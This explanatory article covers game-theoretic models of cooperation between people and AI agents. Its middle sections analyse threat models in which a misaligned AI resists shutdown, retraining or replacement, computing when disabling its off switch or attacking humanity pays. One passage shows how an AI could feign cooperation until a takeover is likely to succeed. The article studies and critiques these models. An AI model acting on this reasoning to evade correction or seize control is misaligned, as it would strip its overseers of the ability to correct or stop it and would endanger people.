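# Cooperation and conflict between humans and AI agents in game theory and simulation

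## The games and the kinds of simulation

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, such as money, safety or survival. The players have traditionally been people, firms and states. Economists and computer scientists now also study games in which some players are AI agents, which are programs that choose actions by themselves, often on behalf of a user.

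Much of this work concerns social dilemmas, games in which individual gain conflicts with the good of the group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind chatbots). Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that slows down under heavy use. Each assistant does best for its user by sending requests as fast as it can, but if most of them do that, everyone waits. Similarly, crawlers collecting training data for language models have already sent so much traffic to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down.

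Other researchers have applied the same calculations to much higher stakes, up to a conflict between humanity and an AI able to fight it. At either scale, the questions are when self-interest leaves both sides worse off, what could prevent that, and whether answers that hold in a model also hold for real people and machines.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting means taking the action that serves oneself at the other's expense. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

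| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns one point more in both cases. Game theorists call an action dominant when, like this one, it is the better choice whatever the other player does. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated.

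Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium doesn't have to be good for any player. If one player switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting, the switching player's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection raises their payoff from 2 to 3.

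Only the order of the four payoffs matters. From highest to lowest, they must be the temptation to defect against a cooperator (3), the reward for mutual cooperation (2), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs. It doesn't depend on malice or mistrust, since even a player who is sure that the other will cooperate earns more by defecting.

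In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, ran the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. They had two colleagues play it one hundred times in a row to see whether the pair would arrive at the equilibrium, but the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this did not make defection irrational in a game played once. Players who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, so cooperation can benefit them if another round is likely enough.

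### The stag hunt and the public goods game

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the reward for mutual cooperation exceeds what a defector gets from a cooperator, so defection is no longer dominant. The game has two Nash equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both hunters prefer the first.

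A hunter's best choice depends on what the other hunter will do. A hunter who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q expects 4q from the stag and 3 from the hare, so the stag is worth trying only if q is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, goes for the hare, which is why game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

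In a stag hunt, two players who would both like to cooperate can fail to because each doubts that the other will. A believable promise would remove that doubt, but it would not secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who believes the other's promise to cooperate does best by defecting. Whether a believable promise is enough for people and an AI to cooperate therefore depends on which of the two games they are playing.

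The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each of n players has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. The total contributed is multiplied by k and split equally among all n players, including those who gave nothing. Willis and colleagues set k at 2, so in a group of four, a player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back. Each player ends with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider among three contributors ends with 2.5, the unit kept plus 1.5 from the pot. Contributing helps the group whenever k is above 1, but keeping the unit is the dominant strategy whenever k is below n.

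Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute. In a group of 64 with the same k, a contributor gets back about 0.03 of the unit, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. Retaliation also becomes harder to target. A player in a two-player game can answer a defector by defecting, but a player who stops contributing in a larger group hurts the other contributors just as much as the free-rider.

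### Evolution with the same payoffs

The analysis so far assumes that players work out their best action. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that this reasoning can go on forever, because each player must think about what the other is thinking. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into biology in the 1970s, doesn't require players to reason this way. It starts from a population in which each individual has a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. They may spread because successful animals have more offspring, or because people copy whoever is doing well. Copying is the natural interpretation when users choose how to set up their AI assistants.

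Suppose that a very large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in the table, with partners meeting at random, and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 2 with probability x, when it meets another cooperator, and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 2x. A defector earns 3 with probability x and 1 with probability 1−x, for an average of 1+2x. Defectors therefore earn one point more on average than cooperators, whatever the value of x. The average payoff across the population is 1+x.

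The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a rate of change. The share of a strategy grows at a speed equal to the share itself times the gap between that strategy's payoff and the average:

dx/dt = x(2x − (1+x)) = −x(1−x)

This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators die out from any mixed start. If they begin at 90% of the population, they fall to 50% after about 2.2 units of time and to 10% after about 4.4. The average payoff falls from 1.9 to 1.1 over the same period, even though everyone who switched was copying someone with a higher payoff. Cooperation lasts only if the population starts with no defectors, because under this equation a strategy that nobody plays can never appear.

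With the stag hunt's payoffs, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1−x)(4x−3). Cooperation spreads to the whole population if more than three quarters of players cooperate at the start, and disappears if fewer do.

Random meeting is a strong assumption, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes simulations in which Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid and let each play only with its neighbours. When the temptation payoff was 2.8 and the reward was 1.1, the players in one population were all defecting within six generations. With the temptation cut to 1.2, cooperators and defectors continued to coexist, even though defection was still the dominant action in every encounter.

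### Copying in finite populations

Real populations are finite, and people sometimes copy the wrong person. Many simulations therefore use a rule that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed in detail. Pick one player, i, and a second, j, at random. Player i takes over j's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

where π_i and π_j are the two players' payoffs. Go back to the prisoner's dilemma in the table, in a large population of which half cooperates. A cooperator earns 1 on average and a defector earns 2. With β at 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 1/(1+e⁻¹), or 0.73. The mistake in the other direction, a defector copying a cooperator, has probability 0.27.

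The intensity of selection, β, sets how much payoffs count when players copy. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50% regardless of payoffs. At β = 10, the cooperator in the example is almost certain to switch. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs, which differs between papers. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs to between 0 and 1 and use β = 1, so even the largest possible gap leads to copying only 73% of the time. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models AI researchers deciding whether to follow ethics guidelines and sets β to 5, so a gap of one full endowment would make copying 99% likely.

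Chance now affects the outcome. Traulsen and colleagues studied a population of 20, adding one point to each payoff in the table. They summed each player's payoffs over all encounters, which puts defectors 21 points ahead. Starting from ten cooperators and ten defectors, their formula gives cooperators about an 11% chance of taking over the population when β is 0.01, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance when β is 0.1.

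The other important setting is the mutation rate, μ, which *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) defines as the probability that a player ignores payoffs and adopts a strategy at random. Without mutation, a finite population eventually settles permanently on one strategy. Mutation keeps the population changing, so modellers report the share of time it spends in each state over the long run. In the population of 20, with β at 0.01, a lone defector takes over a group of cooperators about 54 times as often as a lone cooperator takes over a group of defectors. If mutations are rare, the population therefore consists entirely of defectors about 98% of the time.

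Frequent mutation pushes the shares of the strategies back towards an even split, whatever the payoffs. If a published result shows a few per cent of cooperators, they may therefore come from random mutation rather than from any advantage to cooperating.

The rule is a reasonable rough description of how people copy each other. In the experiments Grujić, Rohl and colleagues (2012) report in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, players were more likely to imitate a more successful neighbour when the payoff gap was larger. They also switched strategies for no visible reason, less often as time went on but always at a substantial rate. This fits poorly with the many models that, as *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes, assume mutation is rare.

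### Four sources of evidence

Some claims about cooperation between people and AI rest on payoff models solved on paper. The researcher writes down a table like the one above and proves what follows from it. The proof is exact and shows which assumption the result depends on. In the prisoner's dilemma, that assumption is the order of the payoffs. If the temptation falls below the reward, the game becomes a stag hunt. But no proof can establish that humanity and an AI, or two companies' assistants, really face payoffs in that order, or that they will reason as the model assumes.

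Simulations with fixed rules can handle situations too messy to solve by hand, such as networks or groups within a larger population. Some are evolutionary, and others are agent-based, meaning that a computer tracks many agents, each following its own rule. LaCroix and Mohseni, for instance, simulated 100 researchers in groups of up to 20 and found that cooperation did worse as groups grew, because one person's contribution made less difference to whether the group succeeded. They offer this as a tentative hypothesis to consider alongside experiments, which seems right.

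A simulation of this kind contains only the strategies that its maker put in. If those are "always cooperate" and "always defect", it cannot produce a player who retaliates once and then forgives. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticize models of hybrid populations, in which people interact with AI agents. These models typically treat the AI agents as independent of one another, but in practice one company may own many of them.

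Language-model agents loosen the limit on strategies. In the usual set-up, a large language model reads the rules and the history of the game and picks the next move. Willis and colleagues instead had three models, all from their makers' smaller and cheaper lines, write strategies in plain words and then turn them into code. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy and some for one that served the group. A population of 512 simulated users then went through the same cycle 2,000 times:

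1. Users play in groups of 4 or of 64, until each has taken part in four games of 20 rounds.
2. Each user compares total payoffs with one random other, and copies that user's choice of model and attitude with the probability that the imitation rule gives.
3. With a probability of 0.25%, the choice of model changes at random, and likewise the choice of attitude.
4. Anyone whose choice has changed draws a new strategy to match.

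In the public goods game, groups of four got 65% of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best, while groups of 64 got 4% of the way. Language models produced the strategies, but the copying still followed a fixed formula, and the players were anonymous and could not talk. Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk, not predictions. Such evidence concerns particular models under particular prompts, and it is doubtful that these agents can also stand in for people.

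Only laboratory games show what people do. Participants play for real money, against each other or against a program, and the experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as whether participants know that their partner is a machine. However, the stakes are small, the sessions are short, and no participant faces an opponent who could ruin them.

Some researchers use both human participants and a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares how often people chose the unsafe action in a simplified race to develop AI with the frequency predicted by an evolutionary model that uses the imitation rule above. Even if the frequencies matched, they would apply to different timescales, because the model describes where a population settles in the long run and the participants played a single short game. Han and colleagues list the link between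 brief experiments and long-run evolution among the field's open questions.

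## Does self-interest lead humanity and an AI into conflict?

Researchers who model a war between humanity and an AI have to assume its payoffs, because nobody can observe them before it happens. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) present what is, to their knowledge, the first formal game of such a conflict. They argue that under today's law the two sides would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by destroying the other or permanently taking away its power.

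Salib and Goldstein consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans by itself. It is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people don't want it to have. In their account, the conflict starts with ownership and doesn't depend on the AI hating anyone. An AI is its developer's property, and the developer may copy, retrain or delete it at will. A company whose AI has goals that overlap with its own by 40% has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, much as software companies retire old versions of their products. But an AI can't achieve its present goals once its owner has deleted or retrained it, so it has reason to resist.

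If an AI resists a company's attempt to switch it off, governments will almost certainly side with the company. The AI may then have to treat all of humanity as its opponent, although the conflict began with one company. Salib and Goldstein call this situation the state of nature, the philosophers' term for life without government, because the law gives the AI no protection.

### Attack or ignore

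Humanity and the AI each choose once between two actions, attack and ignore. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Humanity could attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. The AI could attack through any strategy that might stop people from pursuing their goals. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone and pursuing one's own goals. Each cell lists humanity's payoff first.

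| | **AI attacks** | **AI ignores** |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humanity ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. Each side gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing by attacking an opponent that also attacks. Both therefore attack and get a combined 2,000, compared with 6,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

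The practice of treating humanity and the AI as single players comes from models of war between states. It may be accurate for the AI, since millions of copies with identical goals could act as one if they could coordinate. It is harder to defend for humanity. As Salib and Goldstein point out, a company that shuts down its AI keeps the benefit while everyone else bears most of the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore attack when humanity as a whole would do better to wait, and a game with one human player can't represent this.

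The AI in the game also has what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. It has some chance of escaping human control and also something to lose by trying. This category covers a wide range of systems, but excludes those that people can reliably control, such as GPT-4, and those that could reliably overpower humanity.

An attack is a single, irreversible move. An AI that killed one executive to prevent a shutdown would face reprisals from everyone else, so a limited attack would leave it worse off. The same is true for people who disable an AI only temporarily. The usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation in later rounds, fails here because a player who no longer exists can't retaliate. Threats of legal punishment don't help either, since the AI already expects to be shut down.

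### How much an attack destroys

Salib and Goldstein derive their payoffs from four assumptions:

- A successful attacker gains the resources that the other side would have used.
- Attacks use up or destroy some of what there is to win.
- It is better to attack than to be attacked and have to defend.
- Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

All four are plausible, but they don't produce a prisoner's dilemma by themselves, because they leave open whether the gain from an attack exceeds the damage. In the table, peace is worth 6,000 in total, or 3,000 to each side, while a one-sided attack destroys a sixth of the total and leaves the attacker with the remaining 5,000. With an equal split, attacking a peaceful opponent benefits the attacker only if the attack destroys less than half of the total.

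If a one-sided attack destroyed two thirds of the total, the attacker would end up with 2,000 instead of 3,000, and the game would be a stag hunt. If instead fighting back were so ruinous that a player under attack did better to give in, the game would be chicken. Each side would then want to attack if it expected the other to yield, and the danger is that both would expect this and attack.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that either game could describe the state of nature. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists have applied it widely to conflicts without a government, including those between people, and because it is the hardest of the three games to escape. The second reason is a good one for someone designing a remedy, who should prepare for the hard case, but it has no bearing on how likely that case is.

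### When each side depends on the other

An AGI would probably arrive in an economy that AI systems already help to run, and a war would wreck things that both sides use. The table below compares the state of nature with two variants. Its numbers are illustrative, like the original ones. In the moderate case, the AI manages supply chains and balances the electricity grid, while people still run the power stations and data centres. In the deep case, the AI also relies on human labour to maintain and expand its hardware, and people depend on it for much of their wealth.

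| Payoffs (humanity, AI) | State of nature | Moderate dependence | Deep dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both attack** | 1000, 1000 | 500, 500 | 500, 500 |
| **Only humanity attacks** | 5000, 0 | 3000, 0 | 2000, 0 |
| **Only the AI attacks** | 0, 5000 | 0, 4000 | 0, 3000 |
| **Neither attacks** | 3000, 3000 | 3500, 3500 | 4000, 4000 |

Moderate dependence is not enough to prevent war if only one side loses its incentive to attack. Humanity would now rather leave a peaceful AI alone, since peace is worth 3,500 to it and a successful attack 3,000. But attacking is still the AI's dominant action. It gets 4,000 by attacking a peaceful humanity, and 500 instead of nothing if humanity attacks. Humanity can work this out, so it attacks too, and both end up with 500.

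With deep dependence, each side loses by attacking a peaceful opponent. Humanity's payoff would fall from 4,000 to 2,000, and the AI's from 4,000 to 3,000. A player who expects an attack still does better to fight, getting 500 instead of nothing, so the game is now a stag hunt in which peace and war are both equilibria.

Humanity can think an attack by the AI more likely than not and still do better by staying peaceful. If humanity assigns probability q to an attack, attacking is worth 500q + 2000(1−q) to it and ignoring is worth 4000(1−q), so attacking is better only if q is above 0.8. The same calculation for the AI gives a threshold of two thirds.

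Peace requires much less trust here than cooperation did in the stag hunt with hares, where a hunter needed to be more than 75% sure that the other would cooperate. Humanity needs to be only 20% sure that the AI will cooperate, and the AI needs to be one third sure of humanity. If each side thought the other had a 50% chance of attacking, both would choose peace. Mild suspicion also doesn't escalate. If humanity thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will attack, it stays peaceful, and an AI that knows this has no new reason to be afraid.

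The same two numbers also describe a third equilibrium, in which humanity attacks with probability two thirds and the AI with probability 0.8. Each side's probability is the one that leaves the other indifferent between attacking and not attacking. A high probability therefore means that the other side will attack only if it strongly suspects an attack, not that war will be frequent.

The limits depend on the payoffs, though. The table gives humanity 0 if an AI destroys it without a fight and only slightly more, 500, if it is destroyed while fighting. If people considered destruction without a fight much worse and valued it at −7,500, humanity's limit would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Anyone who thinks that extinction is incomparably bad, and that striking first would reliably prevent it, will get an even lower limit from the same economy.

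The number of AIs also matters. Suppose that humanity faces many independent AIs, must attack all or none of them, and loses everything if even one attacks. If each has a 5% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does passes 80% once there are 32 of them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) makes a related conjecture that a single AI with something to gain from seizing power could destabilize relations among all the others.

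Dependence may not last, either. Suppose an AI at first needs the hardware, money and technical staff of the laboratory that built it. Peace is worth 4,000 to each. The AI gets 1,500 by attacking a peaceful laboratory and 200 if both attack. By the calculation above, it attacks only if it is more than 93% sure that the laboratory will. Later, the AI has other sources of computing power and can maintain itself. Attacking a peaceful laboratory is then worth 5,000 to it, so attacking is dominant again.

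The danger grows well before that point. In the game of deep dependence, raising the AI's payoff from a one-sided attack from 3,000 to 3,500 lowers its limit from two thirds to one half. At 3,900, the limit is one sixth. Better robots could have this effect even if nobody's intentions changed, because the AI would have less need for people to keep the data centres running.

A laboratory that foresees war with an independent AI has a reason to act early. Suppose it gets 2,000 from shutting down the AI while it is still dependent and unprepared, and 800 from a war once the AI is independent. If the laboratory is certain that war will come, it should strike now unless the years of peace before the war are worth more than 1,200. An AI that follows the same reasoning will expect the strike and prepare for it.

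### An AI that only wants to avoid shutdown

The games so far put the whole future into one payoff, whereas Saklakov models the AI's prospects step by step. The AI earns a reward r at each step while it is running. It discounts the future, so a reward one step away counts only γ times as much as the same reward now. At each step under human control, people shut it down for good with probability p. The AI can escape this risk by confronting them, for example by disabling its off switch. A confrontation takes one step, reduces the AI's payoff by C, and always succeeds. Afterwards the AI earns r at every step forever.

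Adding up the discounted rewards, Saklakov finds that confrontation pays if

−C + γr/(1−γ) > r/(1−γ(1−p))

The left side is the value of confronting at once, where the AI loses C and collects its reward from the next step on. The right side is the value of never confronting, which is smaller the more likely a shutdown is. If confronting is worth losing C, the AI gains nothing by waiting, because delay exposes it to more risk of shutdown.

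For a patient AI with γ = 0.99, a 1% risk of shutdown per step and r = 1, staying under human control is worth 50.25 and a cost-free takeover is worth 99. The AI therefore gains from confronting people at any cost up to 48.75, nearly as much as it could expect to earn by cooperating. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% shutdown risk, the highest cost it would accept is only 3.74. An AI with γ = 0.5 would not confront people even if doing so were free and it faced a 50% risk of shutdown at every step, so the danger in this model comes from the AI's concern about the future.

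Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront humanity unless strong alignment or outside controls prevent it. The argument relies partly on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that in a broad class of decision problems, the best policy for most reward functions is to avoid shutdown. "Most" refers to reward functions drawn at random, but developers don't choose goals that way, so the theorem gives a reason for concern but not the probability that any particular AI would avoid shutdown.

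The numerical result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, and that people shut the AI down if it fails. If making the attempt forfeits no reward, its expected value is 99s, which exceeds 50.25 only if s is above about 51%. If making the attempt forfeits 20 steps' worth of reward, s must be above about 71%. An AI of moderate power, in Salib and Goldstein's sense, could easily have a lower chance of success than that.

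This is less reassuring if the AI's chances are improving. If it would succeed with probability 0.5 today and 0.9 in ten steps, a free attempt today is worth 49.5, slightly less than permanent cooperation. Cooperating for ten steps and then confronting humanity is worth about 82, even after allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. During those ten steps, the AI would behave exactly like one that never intended to take over. Saklakov notes that the simple choice between confronting now and never confronting no longer holds if waiting makes success more likely or easier.

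### When people choose the risk of shutdown

Saklakov next adds a human player, who can trust the AI or try to shut it down first. The AI can cooperate or fight. Saklakov proves that if the AI loses nothing by confronting the human, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists. In that case, the AI would fight if the human trusted it, so the human will try to shut it down first, and the AI, expecting this, has no reason to cooperate.

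Saklakov calculates the AI's incentive using a fixed risk of shutdown, p, and then uses that incentive to decide what the AI does when people trust it. But p depends on what people do. If they trust the AI and leave it running, p is zero, and an AI that would fight only to avoid shutdown has no reason to fight. In the example, staying peaceful is then worth 100 to the patient AI, while confronting is worth 99 − C, because the AI loses the reward for the step it spends on the takeover and also bears the cost C. Staying peaceful is better for every value of γ.

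So the theorem doesn't rule out peace with this AI. If people intend to strike, the AI wants to escape first. If they don't, it prefers to cooperate, and people prefer to keep an AI that cooperates. That makes two equilibria, as in a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Saklakov introduces the interaction as an assurance game and mentions that an expected attack would raise p, but the theorem doesn't take this into account.

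The risk of shutdown doesn't have to be zero for peace to be in the AI's interest. With γ at 0.99, a takeover that sacrifices 10 steps' worth of reward is no longer worthwhile once that risk falls below about 0.12% per step. The possibility of failure gives the AI even more reason to keep the peace. At a shutdown risk of 0.1% per step, even a takeover attempt that sacrifices no reward needs a 92% chance of success to be worthwhile.

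But getting the risk that low would be hard. People would have to keep a misaligned AI running when a better one was available, and Salib and Goldstein expect that companies would not. The AI would also have to believe that people would keep it running. And people would have to be right about what the AI wants, which Saklakov argues may be very hard to check, because computing the best policy of a complex agent is intractable in the worst case.

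This argument has a more basic limit. In Saklakov's model the AI earns the same reward after a takeover as before, so it gains only safety. In the state of nature it also gains everything that people would have used. If a takeover multiplies the AI's reward per step by g, then even with no risk of shutdown the AI confronts people when 99g − C is more than 100. With a cost C of 20, an AI that expected to earn at least 22% more per step after a takeover would confront people, however much they trusted it.

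If an AI would fight humanity only out of fear, the two are in a stag hunt, and reassurance can prevent conflict. If the AI would gain by taking over even when nobody threatens it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't help.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Several philosophers think that fear describes the conflict better than self-interest does. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AGI and humanity could end up in all-out war because each is vulnerable to the other. Trying to keep an AGI under control could bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, he argues, since control gives the AI a reason to see people as a threat. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, report that he models this as a stag hunt. He advises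 humanity to surrender first if the AI is likely enough to have cooperative motives, and the probability he requires is fairly moderate.

The advice to surrender follows from the game, but surrender is safe only if the AI is not motivated by gain. Humanity gets nothing if it gives up its defences against an AI with the payoffs of the state of nature. The decision therefore depends on the probability that the AI is cooperative, and humanity has no way to find out whether it is in a one-shot game.

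Mossakowski and Grass share the worry about control but find surrender far too pessimistic. They think a game in which each side moves once and can only attack or surrender is too static, because people could show over time that they are willing to cooperate. Adding options can change the result. Suppose a state can grant an AI computing power in stages, with safeguards, and the AI can make itself useful and its removal damaging. If both do this, each gets 4,800. If either is attacked while doing it, it gets 500, the same as from fighting back. Attacking now never gives a higher payoff than this middle course, and usually gives a much lower one. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, however, because a player who expects an attack gains nothing by switching. The result also assumes, optimistically, that the safeguards protect a player as well as fighting back would.

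Mossakowski and Grass also propose replacing the Nash equilibrium with the Berge equilibrium, in which each player chooses what is best for the other. In the state of nature, both sides would then choose peace, since ignoring the other side gives that side a payoff of 3,000 and attacking gives it nothing. But this assumes goodwill, and the problem arose because goodwill was missing. They say each side would have to know the other's goals, believe that the other was trying to serve its goals in return, and be able to detect betrayal, and that current AI development meets none of these conditions.

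A different objection, from the study of war, is that a game in which each side can only attack or ignore the other leaves no room for a deal. Goldstein (2025) observes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In political scientists' bargaining model, two sides can fight over a pot of resources or agree to divide it. Suppose the pot is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and each loses 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40.

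Goldstein, who helped devise the state-of-nature game, nevertheless thinks bargains between people and AIs would be unusually likely to fail. One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. In the example, an AI that gives itself a 70% chance of winning will accept no less than 60. If humanity puts its chance at 60%, it will want at least 50, and the two demands add up to 110, which is more than the pot.

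Growing AI power causes a separate problem. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 50% to 80%. Fighting will then be worth 70 to it, so humanity can expect to keep no more than 30 in any later deal, which is less than the 40 it would get from fighting today. The AI may sincerely offer a permanent even split, but nothing would force it to keep to the deal once it was stronger. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities partly for this reason. A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect. In the state of nature, a surprise attack is worth 5,000, and no division of 6,000 can give both sides that much.

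If war broke out, it might be hard to contain. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare cities or civilians, or to keep the fighting within certain borders. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have no obvious matching concessions to trade. This supports the assumption that an attack would be all or nothing.

Evolutionary biology offers the most optimistic comparison. Species with conflicting interests rarely wipe each other out on purpose. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could probably destroy most of the world's jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimming somewhere else is easier. People ignore most species in the sea. On this view, an AGI would most likely trade with people, avoid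 them or ignore them. Greater ability need not change that, since it would make cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as extermination.

The comparison shows that conflicting goals are not enough to cause a war, and that an attack has to be worth more than the alternatives. It is weaker evidence about how likely a war is. Most pairs of species hardly meet, so counting them provides little evidence about two parties that need the same electricity and computer chips. Species that people ignore can still be harmed, as many rainforest species were when people wanted the land. An AI that people could shut down would also have a reason to attack them that people have never had for attacking jellyfish, since jellyfish cannot shut people down.

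The wolves and monkeys are closer to the case of deep dependence, since each side gains from having the other around. Their relationship also continues after a wolf takes a young monkey, so both species can learn from what happens, an advantage that a first encounter with an AGI would lack. Goldstein similarly argues that peace in human societies rests on institutions that took a long time to evolve and may not carry over to AI.

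## Evolving populations of people and AI agents

Most dealings between people and AI agents are small and frequent, so people can see what works for others and copy it. Researchers study these dealings with models of hybrid populations, in which simulated people copy successful strategies while AI agents follow a fixed rule. They usually want to know whether a modest number of well-designed AI agents could lead a population to cooperate when it would otherwise defect.

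### One generation, step by step

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, built one of the simplest of these models. It has 100 simulated people and a chosen number of AI agents. They play a version of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Each person is either a cooperator or a defector at any given time. A single update has four steps:

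1. Everyone plays everyone else once, including the AI agents, and each person's score is their average payoff.
2. The program picks one person at random, then picks a role model at random from the people and AI agents.
3. The person copies the role model's strategy with the probability that the imitation rule gives for the chosen intensity of selection, β.
4. The AI agents keep their rule, however badly they score.

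A hundred updates make one generation, because each person then gets one chance to switch on average.

Suppose that b is 2, c is 1, half of the people cooperate, and ten AI agents cooperate with everyone. A cooperator then earns 0.08 on average and a defector earns 1.10. With β at 1, the next update has a 7% chance of turning a defector into a cooperator and a 17% chance of doing the reverse, so cooperation shrinks. With β at 0.1, the chances are 13% and 12%, so cooperation grows even though defectors still earn about one point more. The AI agents make this growth possible because people can copy them, while the agents never copy anyone.

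### Samaritan and discriminatory AI

Booker and colleagues compare two helpful kinds of AI. Samaritan AI cooperates with everyone, including defectors. Discriminatory AI cooperates with people who cooperate and defects against the rest. In the main model, it always recognises which kind of person it is facing.

Samaritan AI gives the same benefit to cooperators and defectors, so defectors' payoffs stay higher by about c, the cost of cooperating, no matter how many Samaritans there are. It can influence people only by setting an example that they copy.

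If discriminatory AI makes up a share α of a large population, cooperators receive αb from it that defectors don't get. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors once αb is greater than c. With b = 5 and c = 1, this requires more than a fifth of the population to be discriminatory AI. With b = 2 and c = 1, it requires more than half. But defectors can't learn to cooperate by imitating discriminatory AI, because it defects against them.

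Which type works better depends on β. The table shows how much of the time the people cooperate in the long run, calculated with Booker and colleagues' formula for 100 people and 30 AI agents, with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Intensity of selection | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.1** | almost 100% | 77% |
| **β = 1** | almost 0% | almost 100% |

When β is low, payoffs hardly affect whom people copy, so the extra income that discriminatory AI gives cooperators has little effect, while the Samaritans' presence as role models has a large one. When β is high, people rarely copy anyone who earns less than they do, so the extra income determines the result. The formula slightly underestimates the cooperation that Samaritans sustain because it counts only populations in which all the people do the same thing. In a large population with the same share of Samaritans and β at 1,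 about 17% of people would keep cooperating.

In large populations, everyone cooperates once the share of Samaritans reaches 1 − e^(−βc). With c = 1, that share is 9.5% when the intensity β is 0.1, 63% when β is 1, and over 99% when β is 5. If a tenth of the population is Samaritan AI, everyone ends up cooperating when β is 0.1, but only about 6% of people do when β is 1, and fewer than one in a thousand when β is 5.

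Under the imitation rule, a low β means that people copy each other almost at random. At β = 0.1, a defector who looks at a Samaritan switches about 47% of the time, although switching lowers their payoff by one point. Booker and colleagues describe a low β as a slow-moving society that views change with caution, but cautious people would seldom switch in either direction. When people copy almost at random, any agent that never changes gradually pulls others towards its own behaviour. AI agents that always defect would spread defection in the same way, and more easily, because defection would have the higher payoff.

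A later journal version of the study, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma through Discriminatory and Samaritan AIs* (2024), adds that people cooperate more if they can tell AI agents from humans and disregard the AI's payoff. This also follows from the copying rule. Samaritans earn low payoffs, so people are more likely to copy them if they ignore those payoffs. In the example with a tenth of the population Samaritan and β at 1, ignoring the AI's payoff would raise the share of cooperators from about 6% to 12%.

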